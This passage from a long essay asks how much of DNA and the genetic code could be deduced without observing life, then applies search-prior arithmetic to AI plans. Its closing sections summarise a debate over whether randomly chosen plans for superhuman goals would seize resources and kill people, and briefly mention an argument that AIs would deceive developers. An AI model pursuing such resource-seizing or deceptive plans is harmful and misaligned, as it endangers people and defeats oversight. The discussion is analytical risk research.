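2. AAA can't have a meaning. If it did, two of that amino acid in a row would be AAAAAA, and a reader who started one base late would still see AAA. The same goes for the other three uniform triplets, which leaves 60.
3. If ABC has a meaning, then two of that amino acid in a row are ABCABC. This contains BCA and CAB out of step, so both of those must be nonsense.
4. The 60 triplets therefore fall into groups of three, like ABC, BCA and CAB, and at most one triplet in each group can have a meaning. That gives 60 ÷ 3 = 20.

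This shows only that there can't be more than 20. To show that 20 is possible, they gave an example, which amounts to ranking the four bases in any order and keeping every triplet whose middle base ranks above the first and no lower than the third. If the middle base is the second in the ranking, there is one choice for the first base and two for the third. If it is the third in the ranking there are two and three choices, and if it is the highest there are three and four. The total is

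1 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 20.

A reader who is off by one base sees a triplet that starts with the middle and third bases of a word. The third base never ranks above the middle one, so this triplet is nonsense. A reader who is off by two sees a triplet that ends with the first and middle bases of the next word. The middle base always ranks above the first, so this triplet is also nonsense.

The argument is elegant and explains the number 20 without any chemistry, but Crick, Griffith and Orgel were cautious about it. They sent the note to the RNA Tie Club, an informal group that Gamow had helped to found, and only 40 copies were made, according to Wellcome Collection's *Comma-less Codes*. They opened it with Francis Bacon's warning that "the subtlety of nature is greater many times than the subtlety of argument", and ended by saying that the problem might conceivably matter to biology but was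 a nice one in any case. A journal published a version the next year as *Codes Without Commas* (1957).

### The experiment of 1961

Nirenberg and Matthaei's experiment, in which RNA made only of uracil produced a protein made only of phenylalanine, came out of biochemical work they had begun in 1959. They broke open bacteria to get a cell extract, and labelled amino acids with radioactive carbon to see which kind ended up in the protein.

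Under the comma-free code, RNA made only of uracil is nonsense wherever the reading starts, so the extract should have made no protein from it. The result counted against the code even though nobody had yet established how many bases made up a group, because a chain of identical bases contains only one kind of group whatever the group's size. UUU, the triplet decoded in the experiment, was one of the four that the proof excluded first.

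Nirenberg announced this at a congress in Moscow in 1961. Caskey and Leder write in *The RNA code* that he spoke first to a small audience and then, at Crick's urging, to the whole congress. Crick was one of the inventors of the comma-free code, which the experiment refuted.

Cells in fact use 61 of the 64 triplets for amino acids. They stay in step by starting at a particular place and counting in threes, which is close to the possibility that Crick, Griffith and Orgel had set aside for lack of evidence. Crick (1968) later suggested that most of the possible triplets came into use fairly early in the code's history, and that the code then froze. (Whether it could have frozen into a different form is a separate question.)

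The mathematics was sound, but it rested on a mistaken premise about cells that had seemed reasonable and that nobody had tested. Comma-free codes became a topic in their own right, and people were still proving theorems about them decades later, as in *A New Result on Comma-Free Codes of Even Word-Length* (1987).

The match with the number 20 made the premise look better supported than it was. Suppose a code with a fixed starting point was equally likely to specify any number of amino acids from 1 to 64, while a comma-free code had to specify exactly 20. Finding 20 would multiply the odds in favour of the comma-free code by 64. But people had been looking for schemes that gave 20 and losing interest in those that didn't. Gamow had already found one, based on quite different assumptions. Anyone who tries enough schemes will find one that fits a single number, so the match was much weaker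 evidence than a factor of 64 suggests.

An AI could make the same mistake, and faster, because it could generate many more schemes. It would do better to keep considering both ways to stay in step and look for an experiment to distinguish them. If it had a laboratory, adding an RNA made of one repeated base would be an obvious choice.

### What deduction can reach

A good reasoner could probably deduce from general premises that an organism contains a stored description, which one part of the organism copies and another part interprets. It could also deduce that the description must be stable and that accidental changes to it must survive copying. It would have good reason to guess that the description is a chain, because a chain is easy to copy from one end to the other. But von Neumann warned in 1949 that people may favour linear codes mainly out of habit, and he suspected that a really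 efficient language would not be linear.

Deduction alone cannot identify the material that carries heredity, because any substance that can hold a varied sequence and be copied meets von Neumann's specification. He took his simple parts for granted, and he admitted that this left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half, which is how such parts are made from real molecules.

The meanings of the triplets cannot be deduced either. Even if the comma-free code had been correct and its 20 triplets were known, there would have been 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, ways to match them with the 20 amino acids. No premise about copying or stability gives a reason to prefer one of these over another.

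A correct specification can mislead someone who combines it with a false belief. Schrödinger correctly required that the hereditary sequence not repeat. But in 1944 most chemists still accepted Levene's view that DNA repeats the same block, and anyone who believed both would have ruled out DNA and chosen protein. A system with access to a laboratory could avoid this mistake by checking whether the bases repeat.

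Most of these people still depended on others having examined cells, because they knew that life exists and had read what biologists had found. Without research on chromosomes and X-ray experiments, Schrödinger would not have known that there was a tiny, stable gene to explain. Gamow and the inventors of the comma-free code needed to know about the four bases and the 20 amino acids, which had taken chemists many decades to identify.

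The objection is weaker against von Neumann. Biology gave him his question and the words "gene" and "mutation", and the existence of organisms assured him that the question had an answer. But the steps of his argument need only a list of parts and Turing's result about machines that follow descriptions, and they would be just as valid if nothing had ever lived. A system that had never heard of living things could follow them if it thought to ask whether a machine can build another as complicated as itself. It would then know that such machines are possible, but not that they already exist in large numbers.

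## Whether the hereditary molecule had to be DNA

Von Neumann identified what a description has to do in a machine that reproduces itself, but many different molecules might do it. How much of DNA someone could predict without seeing it depends on which of its features any molecule doing the same job must have, and which are historical accidents. Chemists have tested which features are necessary by building molecules that differ from DNA in one feature and checking whether they still work.

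### Copying with changes

The ability to be copied isn't rare. *Phosphates, DNA, and the Search for Nonterrean Life* (Benner and Hutter, 2002) gives the example of sodium chlorate, whose crystals are either left-handed or right-handed. Stirring a solution as it crystallises breaks up the first crystal, and the fragments seed new crystals of the same handedness. But the crystal can't pass on changes. If potassium replaces the sodium, the result is a different substance that no longer takes part in the same process.

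A hereditary molecule has to be able to change the information it carries without changing the properties that let it be copied. Benner and Hutter think very few organic molecules can do this, because a single extra methyl group (one carbon atom and three hydrogens) may make a molecule behave quite differently.

A chain of interchangeable units is the obvious candidate for a hereditary molecule because it is easy to copy. No proof rules out a sheet or a branched molecule, but nobody seems to have made one that evolves.

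Copying also requires a way to recognize each unit. Complementary pairing is the simplest one known, and all the alternatives described below use it. But chemists designed those alternatives by starting from DNA, which weakens the evidence that a hereditary molecule must use complementary pairing.

### Phosphate and its charge

In his 1987 article "Why Nature Chose Phosphates", the chemist Frank Westheimer explained the advantages of phosphate as the link between DNA's sugars. LibreTexts' *Prelude to Phosphate Transfer Reactions* summarises the article. Phosphoric acid has three acidic groups. Two can bond to sugars, and the third then loses a hydrogen ion, which leaves the link with a negative charge.

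Water can break the links in DNA's backbone, but the backbone's negative charge repels the electron-rich oxygen atoms that attack them, so DNA lasts much longer. The charge also keeps nucleotides inside the cell, because charged molecules have difficulty crossing the fatty membrane around it.

Some obvious substitutes for phosphate are worse. Sulfuric acid has only two acidic groups, so it would have no charge left after linking two sugars. Benner and Hutter expected such a link to be too reactive to survive in water. Arsenic acid has three acidic groups, like phosphoric acid, but its links to sugars break far too quickly. Phosphate links are stable in water, yet enzymes can cut them easily. Pasek, in *The Origin of the Ionized Linker*, considers other ways of linking the units and judges phosphate the most likely, on geological as well as chemical grounds. Other chemists doubt that the earliest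 life could have obtained enough usable phosphate. If they are right, phosphate may have replaced an earlier linker.

Steven Benner claims more generally that any genetic molecule that works in water needs a repeating charge along its backbone, whether or not phosphate supplies it. His group initially assumed that the charge was unnecessary. In 1985 it began replacing the phosphates in DNA and RNA with sulfones, which have nearly the same shape but no charge. An uncharged molecule might enter cells more easily and block the messenger RNA of a harmful gene, and Watson and Crick's model gave no reason to think the charge mattered for pairing.

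The shortest chains were encouraging, but longer ones were not:

- Two units, G and C, formed a double helix whose overall dimensions matched the natural RNA version to within 0.3 ångströms.
- Two units, A and U, did not form a double helix in the crystal, although the natural version does.
- One chain of eight units folded up on itself so firmly that it came apart only at about 80°C.
- Changing a single base could affect whether a chain dissolved, clumped or folded.

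Benner and Hutter compare the longer chains to proteins, which also fold and can change drastically when one unit changes. They infer the charge's role in DNA from these failures.

The repeated negative charge on DNA's two backbones pushes them as far apart as possible, so the strands can only meet along the outer edges of their bases. Without that constraint, the bases can pair in other ways. When Karst Hoogsteen crystallised adenine and thymine together, they bonded along a different edge of the adenine than they do in DNA.

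The charge also keeps a single strand stretched out, so that it can serve as a template. According to figures Benner and Hutter cite, a chain that becomes ten times longer typically spreads through about 50 times the volume if it is uncharged, and about 200 times if it is charged. Finally, the charge dominates the molecule's behaviour, so the sequence makes little difference to it and most mutations don't interfere with copying. Proteins lack this protection, and in sickle-cell disease one changed amino acid is enough to make haemoglobin come partly out of solution.

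Peptide nucleic acid, or PNA, was already a problem for this theory in 2002. Its backbone has no charge, but short PNA chains bind to DNA more strongly than a matching DNA strand does. Benner and Hutter replied that PNA still paired correctly at 20 units but would fold and clump once it was long enough. They cited some published evidence of clumping, but for much of the rest they cited the web pages of companies that sell PNA. They admitted that they could not settle the question.

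In a later result that is harder to dismiss, Philipp Holliger's group replaced one of the oxygen atoms on each phosphate with a small carbon group, which removes the charge. *Application of Nucleic Acid Frameworks in the Construction of Nanostructures* reports that engineered enzymes can make this polymer, called phNA, and that researchers have evolved it in the laboratory. So a repeating charge isn't necessary when chemists supply engineered enzymes. It could still be necessary for a long molecule that has to function without them, as the first genetic molecules presumably did.

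### Other sugars

The sugar is easier to replace. Even on Earth, some viruses store their genes in RNA, with its slightly different sugar.

In 2012 Vitor Pinheiro, Holliger and colleagues went much further with six synthetic polymers, as *De Novo Nucleic Acids*, a 2020 review, describes. They used altered sugars, or rings that take the place of a sugar, but kept the natural bases. *Crystallographic analysis of engineered polymerases synthesizing phosphonomethylthreosyl nucleic acid* explains how researchers usually copy polymers like these:

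1. An engineered enzyme reads a DNA sequence and builds the synthetic polymer to match.
2. Another engineered enzyme reads the polymer and writes the sequence back into DNA.
3. Ordinary laboratory methods make many copies of the DNA, which can start the next round.

If the researchers keep only the polymers that do some task well, such as binding to a chosen protein, the population evolves.

These experiments show that a chain with a different sugar can store a message that can be read back. They provide less evidence about whether an organism could use such a chain as its hereditary molecule, because every round passes the message through DNA and uses modified versions of enzymes that evolved to handle DNA or RNA.

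One of the six, threose nucleic acid (TNA), has a simpler sugar than DNA, and its backbone is one atom shorter per unit. *Enzymatic Primer-Extension with Glycerol-Nucleoside Triphosphates on DNA Templates* mentions the idea that TNA came before RNA or DNA in the history of life. It also describes a polymer with glycerol, a three-carbon molecule, in place of the sugar. This polymer forms stable double strands, and a natural enzyme can copy it accurately into DNA, though only for a short distance.

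Not every sugar works in a hereditary molecule. Albert Eschenmoser's group made a series of alternatives to find out why life uses ribose, and *Synthetic Life with Alternative Nucleic Acids as Genetic Materials* notes that the versions with allose and altrose paired very weakly. All of these candidates look plausible on paper, so the right sugar is hard to predict by reasoning alone.

### Other letters

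The four bases are replaceable too. In 2019 a team that included Benner presented "hachimoji" DNA (Japanese for "eight letters"), which has the four natural bases plus four artificial ones called P, Z, B and S. P pairs with Z, and B with S. The molecule forms double helices, and an enzyme from a virus can copy it into RNA.

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structural basis of transcription of the hachimoji eight-letter alphabet*, tested whether the enzyme that *E. coli* uses to copy its own genes into RNA can also copy artificial bases. They put one artificial base at a time in a DNA template and supplied each of the eight RNA letters separately. In every case the enzyme added the correct partner within 15 seconds. It added P opposite Z, and Z opposite P, about half as fast as it added C opposite G.

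The two common mistakes were U opposite B and G opposite Z. The second probably happens because Z loses a hydrogen ion rather easily and then has the right pattern to bond with G. At pH 7.4, typical of a cell, about 28% of free Z molecules would be in that state. Li and colleagues switched to a modified Z that loses the ion less easily, which lowers the figure to less than 0.3%, and the mistake became much rarer. The test probably overestimates the error rate, because the correct letter was not available to the enzyme.

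Nobody has yet shown that a cell can translate all eight letters into protein, although researchers have used the B–S pair to add an amino acid to proteins made outside cells. *High-Order Quantum-Mechanical Analysis of Hydrogen Bonding in Hachimoji and Natural DNA* describes how, in 2014, Malyshev and colleagues introduced a different artificial pair into the DNA of a living organism, which passed it on.

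The case for a small alphabet is stronger than the case for exactly four letters. Each unit holds 1 bit in a two-letter alphabet, 2 bits with four letters and 3 bits with eight, so an eight-letter alphabet could store the human genome's information in 2 billion units instead of 3 billion. But more letters give the copying enzyme more ways to make a mistake. *How proton transfer impacts hachimoji DNA* cites a mathematical model by the biologist Eörs Szathmáry in which four letters are one of the best compromises.

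The size of the alphabet also affects how many letters are needed to specify each amino acid. With two letters instead of four, a cell would need groups of five to specify 20 amino acids and a stop signal (2⁵ = 32), and with eight letters it would need only pairs (8² = 64). Someone who predicted the wrong alphabet could therefore fail to predict that the code uses triplets.

### A million candidates

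Cleaves, Butch and colleagues tried to count the possible alternatives by computer in *One Among Millions* (2019). *227 Views of RNA* (Cleaves, Meringer and Goodwin, 2015) had covered only RNA's isomers, which are molecules made of the same atoms in a different arrangement.

The 2019 search began with chemical formulas for molecules similar to the units of nucleic acids. As Gizmodo explains, each structure needed a part that another molecule could recognize, like the bases in DNA, and points where the units could join into a chain. The researchers used a second program to look for structures they had missed, removed any that broke rules of chemistry, and compared the rest with databases of known molecules. According to Live Science's *DNA Just One of More Than 1 Million Possible 'Genetic Molecules'*, more than 1,160,000 remained.

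Nobody made these molecules for the study, and a molecule that looks right on paper may not work. A long sulfone chain has the right bases at the right distances, so a program that checks for attachment points would accept it, but it fails because of how it folds in water. Jim Cleaves told Tokyo Tech News that chemists knew of "maybe 20 or 30" effective analogues. If one candidate in 10,000 worked, there would be 116 working molecules, but nobody knows the true proportion.

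The number also depends on how the researchers defined "similar to a nucleic acid". *Exploring astrobiology using in silico molecular structure generation* gives estimates of between 10³³ and 10¹⁸⁰ for all possible organic structures, so a looser definition could produce a far longer list. Even so, 1.16 million candidates is not very many for a system that can test its ideas. If the candidates were equally likely, picking out one would take only about 20 bits of relevant evidence.

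### Whether the code is an accident

The genetic code looks like a better example of a historical accident. Crick suggested in 1968 that the meanings of the triplets could have settled largely by chance, an idea he called the "frozen accident". Once organisms had many proteins, a change to one triplet's meaning would have altered nearly all of them at once and would almost certainly have been fatal. The code was then stuck, even if a better one was possible. The exceptions fit this quite well. Human mitochondria, whose code differs slightly, make only 13 proteins, so a change would have done less damage.

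But the code isn't random. Triplets that differ by one base often specify the same amino acid or a chemically similar one, which limits the harm from mistakes. Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, measured how unusual this is. They kept the real code's stop signals and its groups of triplets, so UUU and UUC, for instance, always specified the same amino acid. They shuffled the 20 amino acids among the groups at random to produce a million alternative codes.

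They gave each code a score based on polar requirement, a measure of how an amino acid interacts with water. For every possible change of one base, they squared the difference in polar requirement between the old amino acid and the new one. A change from an amino acid with a value of 5 to one with a value of 8 counts as (8 − 5)² = 9, and a change that leaves the amino acid the same counts as 0. The code's score is the average over all changes, and a lower score is better.

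When all errors counted equally, 114 of the million random codes did better than the real one. Freeland and Hurst then weighted the errors to reflect how ribosomes misread RNA. Ribosomes misread the third base of a triplet most often and the second least often, and at the first two positions they tend to confuse bases of similar size. With these weights, the real code scored 2.63 and the random codes averaged 7.63. Only one random code did better, with 2.61.

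The figure of one in a million is less reliable than it seems. Freeland and Hurst warned that the data on misreading were limited and that there was no strong reason to square the differences rather than treat them another way. Later studies that scored codes differently found proportions that varied widely but were usually small. The code's history could also explain some of the pattern, since amino acids that cells make by the same chemical pathway tend to have triplets with the same first base.

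If the figure is right and natural selection explains it, a reasoner could expect the code to resist errors well. It would still be very hard to predict which code it is. A millionth of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match 20 amino acids with 20 groups is 2.4 trillion codes, all of which resist errors about as well as ours. The single better code that Freeland and Hurst found is not much like the real one.

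#### The information in the table

If no law fixes the meaning of any triplet, it is easy to calculate how much there is to learn. Each of the 64 triplets has one of 21 possible meanings, 20 amino acids or "stop". The amount of information in the whole table is

64 × log₂ 21 = 64 × 4.39 ≈ 281 bits.

A reasoner with no evidence would have about one chance in 4 × 10⁸⁴ of guessing the genetic code correctly. If it knew the groups of triplets and the positions of the stop signals, it would still need about 61 bits of information. If it also knew that the code was among the best millionth, and could identify that millionth, it would still need about 41 bits.

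These are tiny amounts of information. The full 281 bits would fit into 36 characters of plain text, but an AI would have to get them by observing organisms that use the code, or from somebody who has observed them.

### What someone could expect without seeing life

The evidence suggests very different levels of confidence for different features:

| Feature | Is it a requirement? | What could have been different |
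|---|---|---|
| Linear chain | Probably | Nobody seems to have made another shape that evolves |
| Small alphabet | Probably, but not exactly four letters | Eight letters work in the laboratory |
| Complementary pairing | Some form of recognition is necessary, and pairing is the simplest known | Another method of recognition might work |
| Charged backbone | Probably, for long chains in water | phNA evolves without a charge, with help from engineered enzymes |
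| Phosphate | Perhaps | Other charged links are conceivable |
| DNA's sugar | No | RNA, TNA and several other polymers |
| A, T, G and C | No | P, Z, B and S, among others |
| Meanings of the triplets | Only the general pattern, if that | Possibly trillions of codes that are just as good |

DNA is one kind of genetic polymer, so it can't be more probable than a genetic polymer, and it could be far less probable. A reasoner who had never seen Earth's life could therefore be right to expect a genetic polymer without expecting DNA. Suppose, for illustration, that it gave a 90% chance to a genetic polymer, a 70% chance that such a polymer would contain phosphate, and then 10% each to the right sugar and the right set of bases. Its probability for DNA would be 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.6%.

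### The case for convergence

Some scientists think life had fewer options than this suggests. A list of possible molecules doesn't show which could form on a young planet, or which would survive competition with the others. If only a few could, life might arrive at nearly the same chemistry wherever it began. Early organisms might have started with something like TNA and switched to RNA and DNA because these worked better, which would make DNA less of an accident than it appears.

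Phosphate is the strongest example. Benner and Hutter concede that other charged backbones are conceivable, but say they "would not be surprised" to find phosphate in genetic molecules everywhere. As for the genetic code, Yarus argues in *Optimal evolution of the standard genetic code* that codes close to ours would arise often enough to appear in populations of 1,000 to 10,000 if triplets first acquired single meanings and looser pairing rules developed later. This is weaker support for convergence the more of the real code the model's starting assumptions already contain.

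All known organisms use nucleic acids, but this is very weak evidence for convergence, because they share a common ancestor and so count as only one case.

Convergence also wouldn't make DNA easy to deduce. A reasoner would have to know which starting materials a young planet had and then work out which polymers would outcompete the others, perhaps using computer searches of early-Earth chemistry. It would face the difficulties described earlier of calculating how large molecules behave without measurements to check against. Convergence seems quite plausible for the charge and perhaps for phosphate, but there is little evidence of it for the particular bases, and less for the amino acid each triplet specifies.

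A second, independent form of life would be much better evidence than anything now available. Benner and Hutter propose looking for one on Mars or on Jupiter's moon Europa without assuming that it uses DNA. Their instrument would use a surface with many charges of one sign to catch any long molecule with many charges of the opposite sign. If it caught a molecule with phosphate in its backbone, from an organism unrelated to life on Earth, the case for convergence would be much stronger.

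## How to reason about an unconstrained search for inventions

A system that someone asks for inventions of any kind can ignore how life on Earth happens to work. The request sounds unconstrained, but nobody can run such a search without settling five things:

1. The success criterion, which is the test a design has to pass. "Stores a message" and "stores a message that can be copied" are different tests.
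2. The language in which the search writes its designs. A program that writes only circuit diagrams will never return a molecule.
3. The weight of each design, or how often the search tries it compared with the others.
4. The budget, meaning how many designs the search can try and how carefully it can test them.
5. The parts available, such as atoms, enzymes or electronic components.

If the person requesting inventions doesn't specify the language of the designs, the weight given to each design, the available parts or the success criterion, something else will determine them. For example, if somebody asks a language model for a thousand inventions, the designs will be in English. The weights will come from the model's training text, so ideas that resemble things people already make will tend to come first. The model will probably assume parts that an engineer could buy. Unless somebody builds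 the inventions, they will be judged by whether a reader finds the descriptions convincing. All of this is prior knowledge, and it would remain even if the training text had never mentioned DNA.

### The chance of returning a particular design

The simplest kind of search draws a design at random in proportion to its weight and tests it. If the design passes, the search returns it, and if not, the search draws again. When the budget is large enough for something to pass eventually, the chance of returning a design d is

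P(d) = w(d) × s(d) ÷ Σ w(x) × s(x)

Here w is a design's weight, s is the probability that it passes the test, and the sum covers every design x that the language can express. DNA's chance therefore depends on the other designs as well as on how well DNA works.

Suppose there are a million candidate polymers, all equally likely to be picked. 1,000 of them can store a message and be copied, and DNA is one of these. A search for a polymer that can do both would then return DNA 0.1% of the time.

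The working designs could also include a memory that isn't a molecule, such as a strip of magnetized spots with a machine to duplicate it. If its description is 10 bits shorter than a polymer's, a simplicity prior gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of any one polymer, because each bit saved doubles the weight. The total weight is then 1,000 + 1,024 = 2,024. DNA's share falls to 1 in 2,024, or about 0.05%, and the chance of getting any polymer at all falls to about half.

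Changing the criterion can undo this. If the memory must work in water and be made from simple chemicals, the magnetic strip fails, and so do some of the polymers. The table assumes that 100 polymers pass, and that only 20 pass if the criterion also rules out help from enzymes.

| Success criterion | Designs that pass | Chance of DNA | Chance of any polymer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores a message and can be copied (polymers only) | 1,000 polymers | 0.1% | 100% |
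| The same, with the magnetic strip allowed | 1,000 polymers and the strip | 0.05% | 49% |
| Must also work in water, from simple chemicals | 100 polymers, including DNA | 1% | 100% |
| The same, without enzymes | 20 polymers, perhaps not including DNA | 5% or 0% | 100% |

The last row matters because cells use enzymes both to make DNA's units and to copy DNA. A criterion meant to describe the conditions of life could easily exclude DNA.

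A larger budget makes the search more likely to find something, but in this kind of search it doesn't change which working design is most likely to be found. With the strip allowed, about one draw in 500 succeeds, so 1,000 tests will find a working design 87% of the time. Under the stricter rule about water, only one draw in 10,000 succeeds, and 1,000 tests will find nothing about 90% of the time. The stricter rule removes DNA's rivals but doesn't help the search reach DNA any sooner, so the chance of getting DNA within those 1,000 tests rises only from 0.04% to 0.1%. With an unlimited budget, it would rise twentyfold.

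Asking for many answers helps more. If the search for any copyable memory returns 1,000 answers, with repeats allowed, the chance that DNA appears at least once is about 39%. But if the search is for inventions of any kind, DNA competes with far more possible answers. If a lever passes the usefulness test and takes 50 fewer bits to describe than DNA, it will come up about 10¹⁵ times as often.

The choice of language can change these figures just as much. If the language includes a chemist's list of 1,024 standard components, adenine among them, naming one component takes 10 bits. Without that list, adenine has to be described atom by atom. Its 15 atoms take 45 bits at 3 bits each, not counting the bits needed to describe how they are connected. The 35 extra bits reduce the weight of a design that uses adenine by a factor of about 34 billion. Rivals built from other molecules on the list would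 lose weight too, but the magnetic strip might not.

The chemist's list is also a form of leakage. It includes adenine because somebody found adenine in living things and thought it worth naming. Adding the word "DNA" to the language would leak even more, since the molecule's design would then be very short.

The real number of candidates, the share that work and the lengths of their descriptions are all unknown. The count of 1.16 million possible nucleic acid analogues, for instance, did not involve testing which ones work. The formula therefore can't give the probability that an AI would invent DNA, but it shows which figures an estimate would need.

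### Why no search is best at everything

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a search that does best on every problem, which would make choosing weights unnecessary. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) describes the original result for searches, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. If every possible problem counts equally and no search repeats a test, then every search does only as well, on average, as picking designs at random.

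Suppose there are three designs, and each either works or fails. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. Whichever design the search tries first works in four of them. If it fails, four worlds remain, and each of the other designs works in two of those. If the second design also fails, two worlds remain, and the last design works in one. The search can choose its second test after seeing the first result, but that result gives no information about the designs it hasn't tried.

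In such a setting, as Everitt and colleagues point out, a search that always moves towards better designs takes as long to find the best one as a search that always moves towards worse ones. They also report Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint's later finding that the theorem holds if and only if shuffling the scores among the designs never changes a world's probability.

Chemistry doesn't meet this condition. If a chain of 20 units dissolves in water and pairs correctly, a chain of 21 units probably will too, although such trends can break down, as they did with the sulfone chains. If the scores were shuffled, the first chain's success would be no evidence about the second.

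*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often cite the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that general-purpose algorithms can't exist. It responds by giving simpler problems more weight, and under that weighting some algorithms perform better than others.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) offer evidence in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems tend to be simple. They measure the complexity of a data set by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A random string has at most about a one in a million chance of being compressible by 21 bits or more, but Goldblum and colleagues could compress the labels in most of the real data sets they tried by much more than that.

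They also found that neural networks share this preference for simplicity. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, and networks designed for vision still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. GPT-3 assigned higher probability to simple sequences of numbers, and so did language models that had received no training.

These data sets aren't a fair sample of all possible problems, since people tend to collect data in which they expect a pattern. But an inventor's problems also come from the physical world, so the theorems seem to be little obstacle to an AI good at inventing many different things.

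The simplicity prior is a weak guide by itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that it gives some searches an advantage, but only a small one. Part of the reason is that some simple problems are very hard to search. "Only design number 618,033 works" is a short description, and numbering any one of a million designs takes 20 bits. There are a million such worlds, one for each design, so together they have about as much weight as a single world with a description 20 bits shorter. Across these worlds, a search has to try half a million designs on average. If they make up a tenth of the total weight, the average over all worlds is at least 50,000 tests.

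An AI can't invent well if all it knows about its problem is that the answer is probably simple. To invent a hereditary molecule, for example, it might also need to know how charged chains behave in water, which people learned from failed experiments.

### A plan chosen at random

The formula applies to plans as well as molecules. In 2023, Rob Bensinger used a search of this kind in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* to argue that very ambitious technical goals are dangerous in themselves. The piece is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI.

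Bensinger imagines someone choosing at random from all the plans that anybody could write down in an existing formal language, with the choice weighted by length. The person knows only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly difficult goal. His example is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means software that reproduces the workings of a brain at high speed. He argues that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, for three reasons:

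- The goal is so hard that a successful plan usually involves gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things.
- A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats, whatever its goal. Bensinger calls these convergent instrumental strategies.
- People's bodies, food, water and air are resources, and people are a possible threat because they could build a rival AI.

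The only criterion for success here is a working emulation, and the search can use anything within reach as parts. A test of whether an emulation works doesn't favour plans that leave people alive, just as a test of whether a memory works doesn't favour phosphate. The argument is sound so far, and it is a good reason to be careful about what a criterion omits.

But a criterion that doesn't favour survival favours death only if lethal plans have more total weight than harmless ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* doubts that they do. Even if lethal plans succeed more often, so that many slight variations on them also work, they don't necessarily have more total weight under a simplicity prior.

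The arithmetic supports the commenter. Suppose a lethal plan has 1,024 working versions. Specifying one takes 10 extra bits, so each version has 1/1,024 the weight of a plan that is 10 bits shorter. Together, the versions have no more weight than that one shorter plan, so having more versions gives the lethal plan no advantage.

A plan's length can also matter more than its chance of success. Suppose a lethal plan succeeds 90% of the time and a harmless plan succeeds 10% of the time. If the harmless plan is 10 bits shorter, the search returns it 99.1% of the time, because 1,024 × 0.1 is much larger than 1 × 0.9. If the lethal plan is 10 bits shorter, the search returns the lethal plan 99.99% of the time.

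It is hard to say whether safe or dangerous plans would be shorter. A plan that protects people has to describe what to protect, which supports Bensinger's conclusion, but a plan that seizes control of the world's resources has to describe how to do so, which counts against it. The shortest plans might specify a program that works out the steps instead of listing them, in which case the danger would depend on that program.

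#### Whether the danger lies in the plans

Bensinger writes that the danger is "in the task itself". Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on why agents with different goals might all seek power, disagrees in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. A possible plan does nothing until something chooses it, and Turner argues that any prediction must include an assumption about how plans are chosen. Weighting plans by length is one such assumption.

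Turner separates the danger that comes from the task from the danger that comes from how the AI chooses a plan, by comparing the plan most likely to succeed with the safe plan most likely to succeed. The difference in their chances of success is the alignment tax. If no safe plan could succeed, the danger would come from the task, whereas any danger would come from how the AI chooses if safe plans were easy to find. In between, the size of the tax depends on the world, and how the AI chooses determines whether it accepts a lower chance of success in order to be safe.

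A reply in the comments compares plans to gas particles. When an open door connects two equal containers, almost every arrangement of the particles leaves plenty on both sides. With only 100 particles, the chance of finding them all on the left is about one in 10³⁰. This is a good first explanation of why closing the door won't trap all the gas on one side, even though a fast enough device could in principle let particles through in only one direction. "Most successful plans are lethal" may be a good first explanation of the same kind.

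Turner still objects to treating the problem as a property of the plans alone. The commenter claims only that nobody has shown whether the two cases are alike. Physicists have good reason to treat the arrangements of a gas as equally likely, because collisions keep mixing the particles. Anyone who wants to use the analogy would have to show that training an AI has a similar effect on plans.

#### Whether training samples plans at random

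Bensinger says that current machine learning is on track to produce systems whose plans resemble random plans more than those of a civilization of brilliant humans. He concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, criticized an earlier version of this claim. Developers train neural networks mostly by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps that each reduce its errors a little. Pope said this is nothing like sampling at random from all the networks that make few errors.

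Others disputed this in comments on the GreaterWrong copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. One cited a study in which gradient descent favoured much the same networks as repeatedly choosing all the parameters at random until the errors happened to be low. Another said the paper Pope relied on showed only that the weights differ from what some people had assumed, so training still amounts to a kind of random sampling.

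Pope answered that one can describe any process as random sampling with some set of weights, so the description alone predicts nothing. This seems right, and it applies equally to a search for inventions. People who expect disaster have to say what the weights are and why those weights favour lethal plans. Evidence about which networks training tends to produce also doesn't settle which plans those networks write, because a simple network doesn't necessarily write short plans.

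Another disagreement is about whether learning from human writing makes a model think in largely human ways. Some commenters expect it to, and so expect the model to propose plans like ours. Bensinger replies that a system can predict people without being like them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being like a cloud. Both points seem partly right. A modern language model asked for a memory device will probably suggest something an engineer might, which is very unlike a random draw from all working designs. But heavy training on whether its designs succeed could move its weights away from those it learned from human writing.

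Turner makes a related complaint in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, where he quotes Pope and Nora Belrose against another argument that relies on counting possibilities, this one concluding that AIs are likely to deceive their developers. These objections show that we can't tell which plan, or which polymer, a real system will choose by counting the possible ones. None of them shows that ambitious AI systems are safe, and Turner says explicitly that he isn't claiming this.

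### Inventions people can foresee

A system can sometimes estimate whether a kind of design could work before anyone has built one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that it can do this using calculations from physical law and the abilities of living things. Inventors knew that flight was possible because birds could fly. Algae show that a solar-powered factory a few thousandths of a millimetre across can copy itself in less than a day.

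Their best example is a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. He estimated that all the books in the world contained about 10¹⁵ bits, and allowed 100 atoms for each bit. That makes 10¹⁷ atoms, or a cube with about 460,000 atoms along each side. At roughly a quarter of a nanometre per atom, the cube is just over a tenth of a millimetre wide, the size of a barely visible speck of dust.

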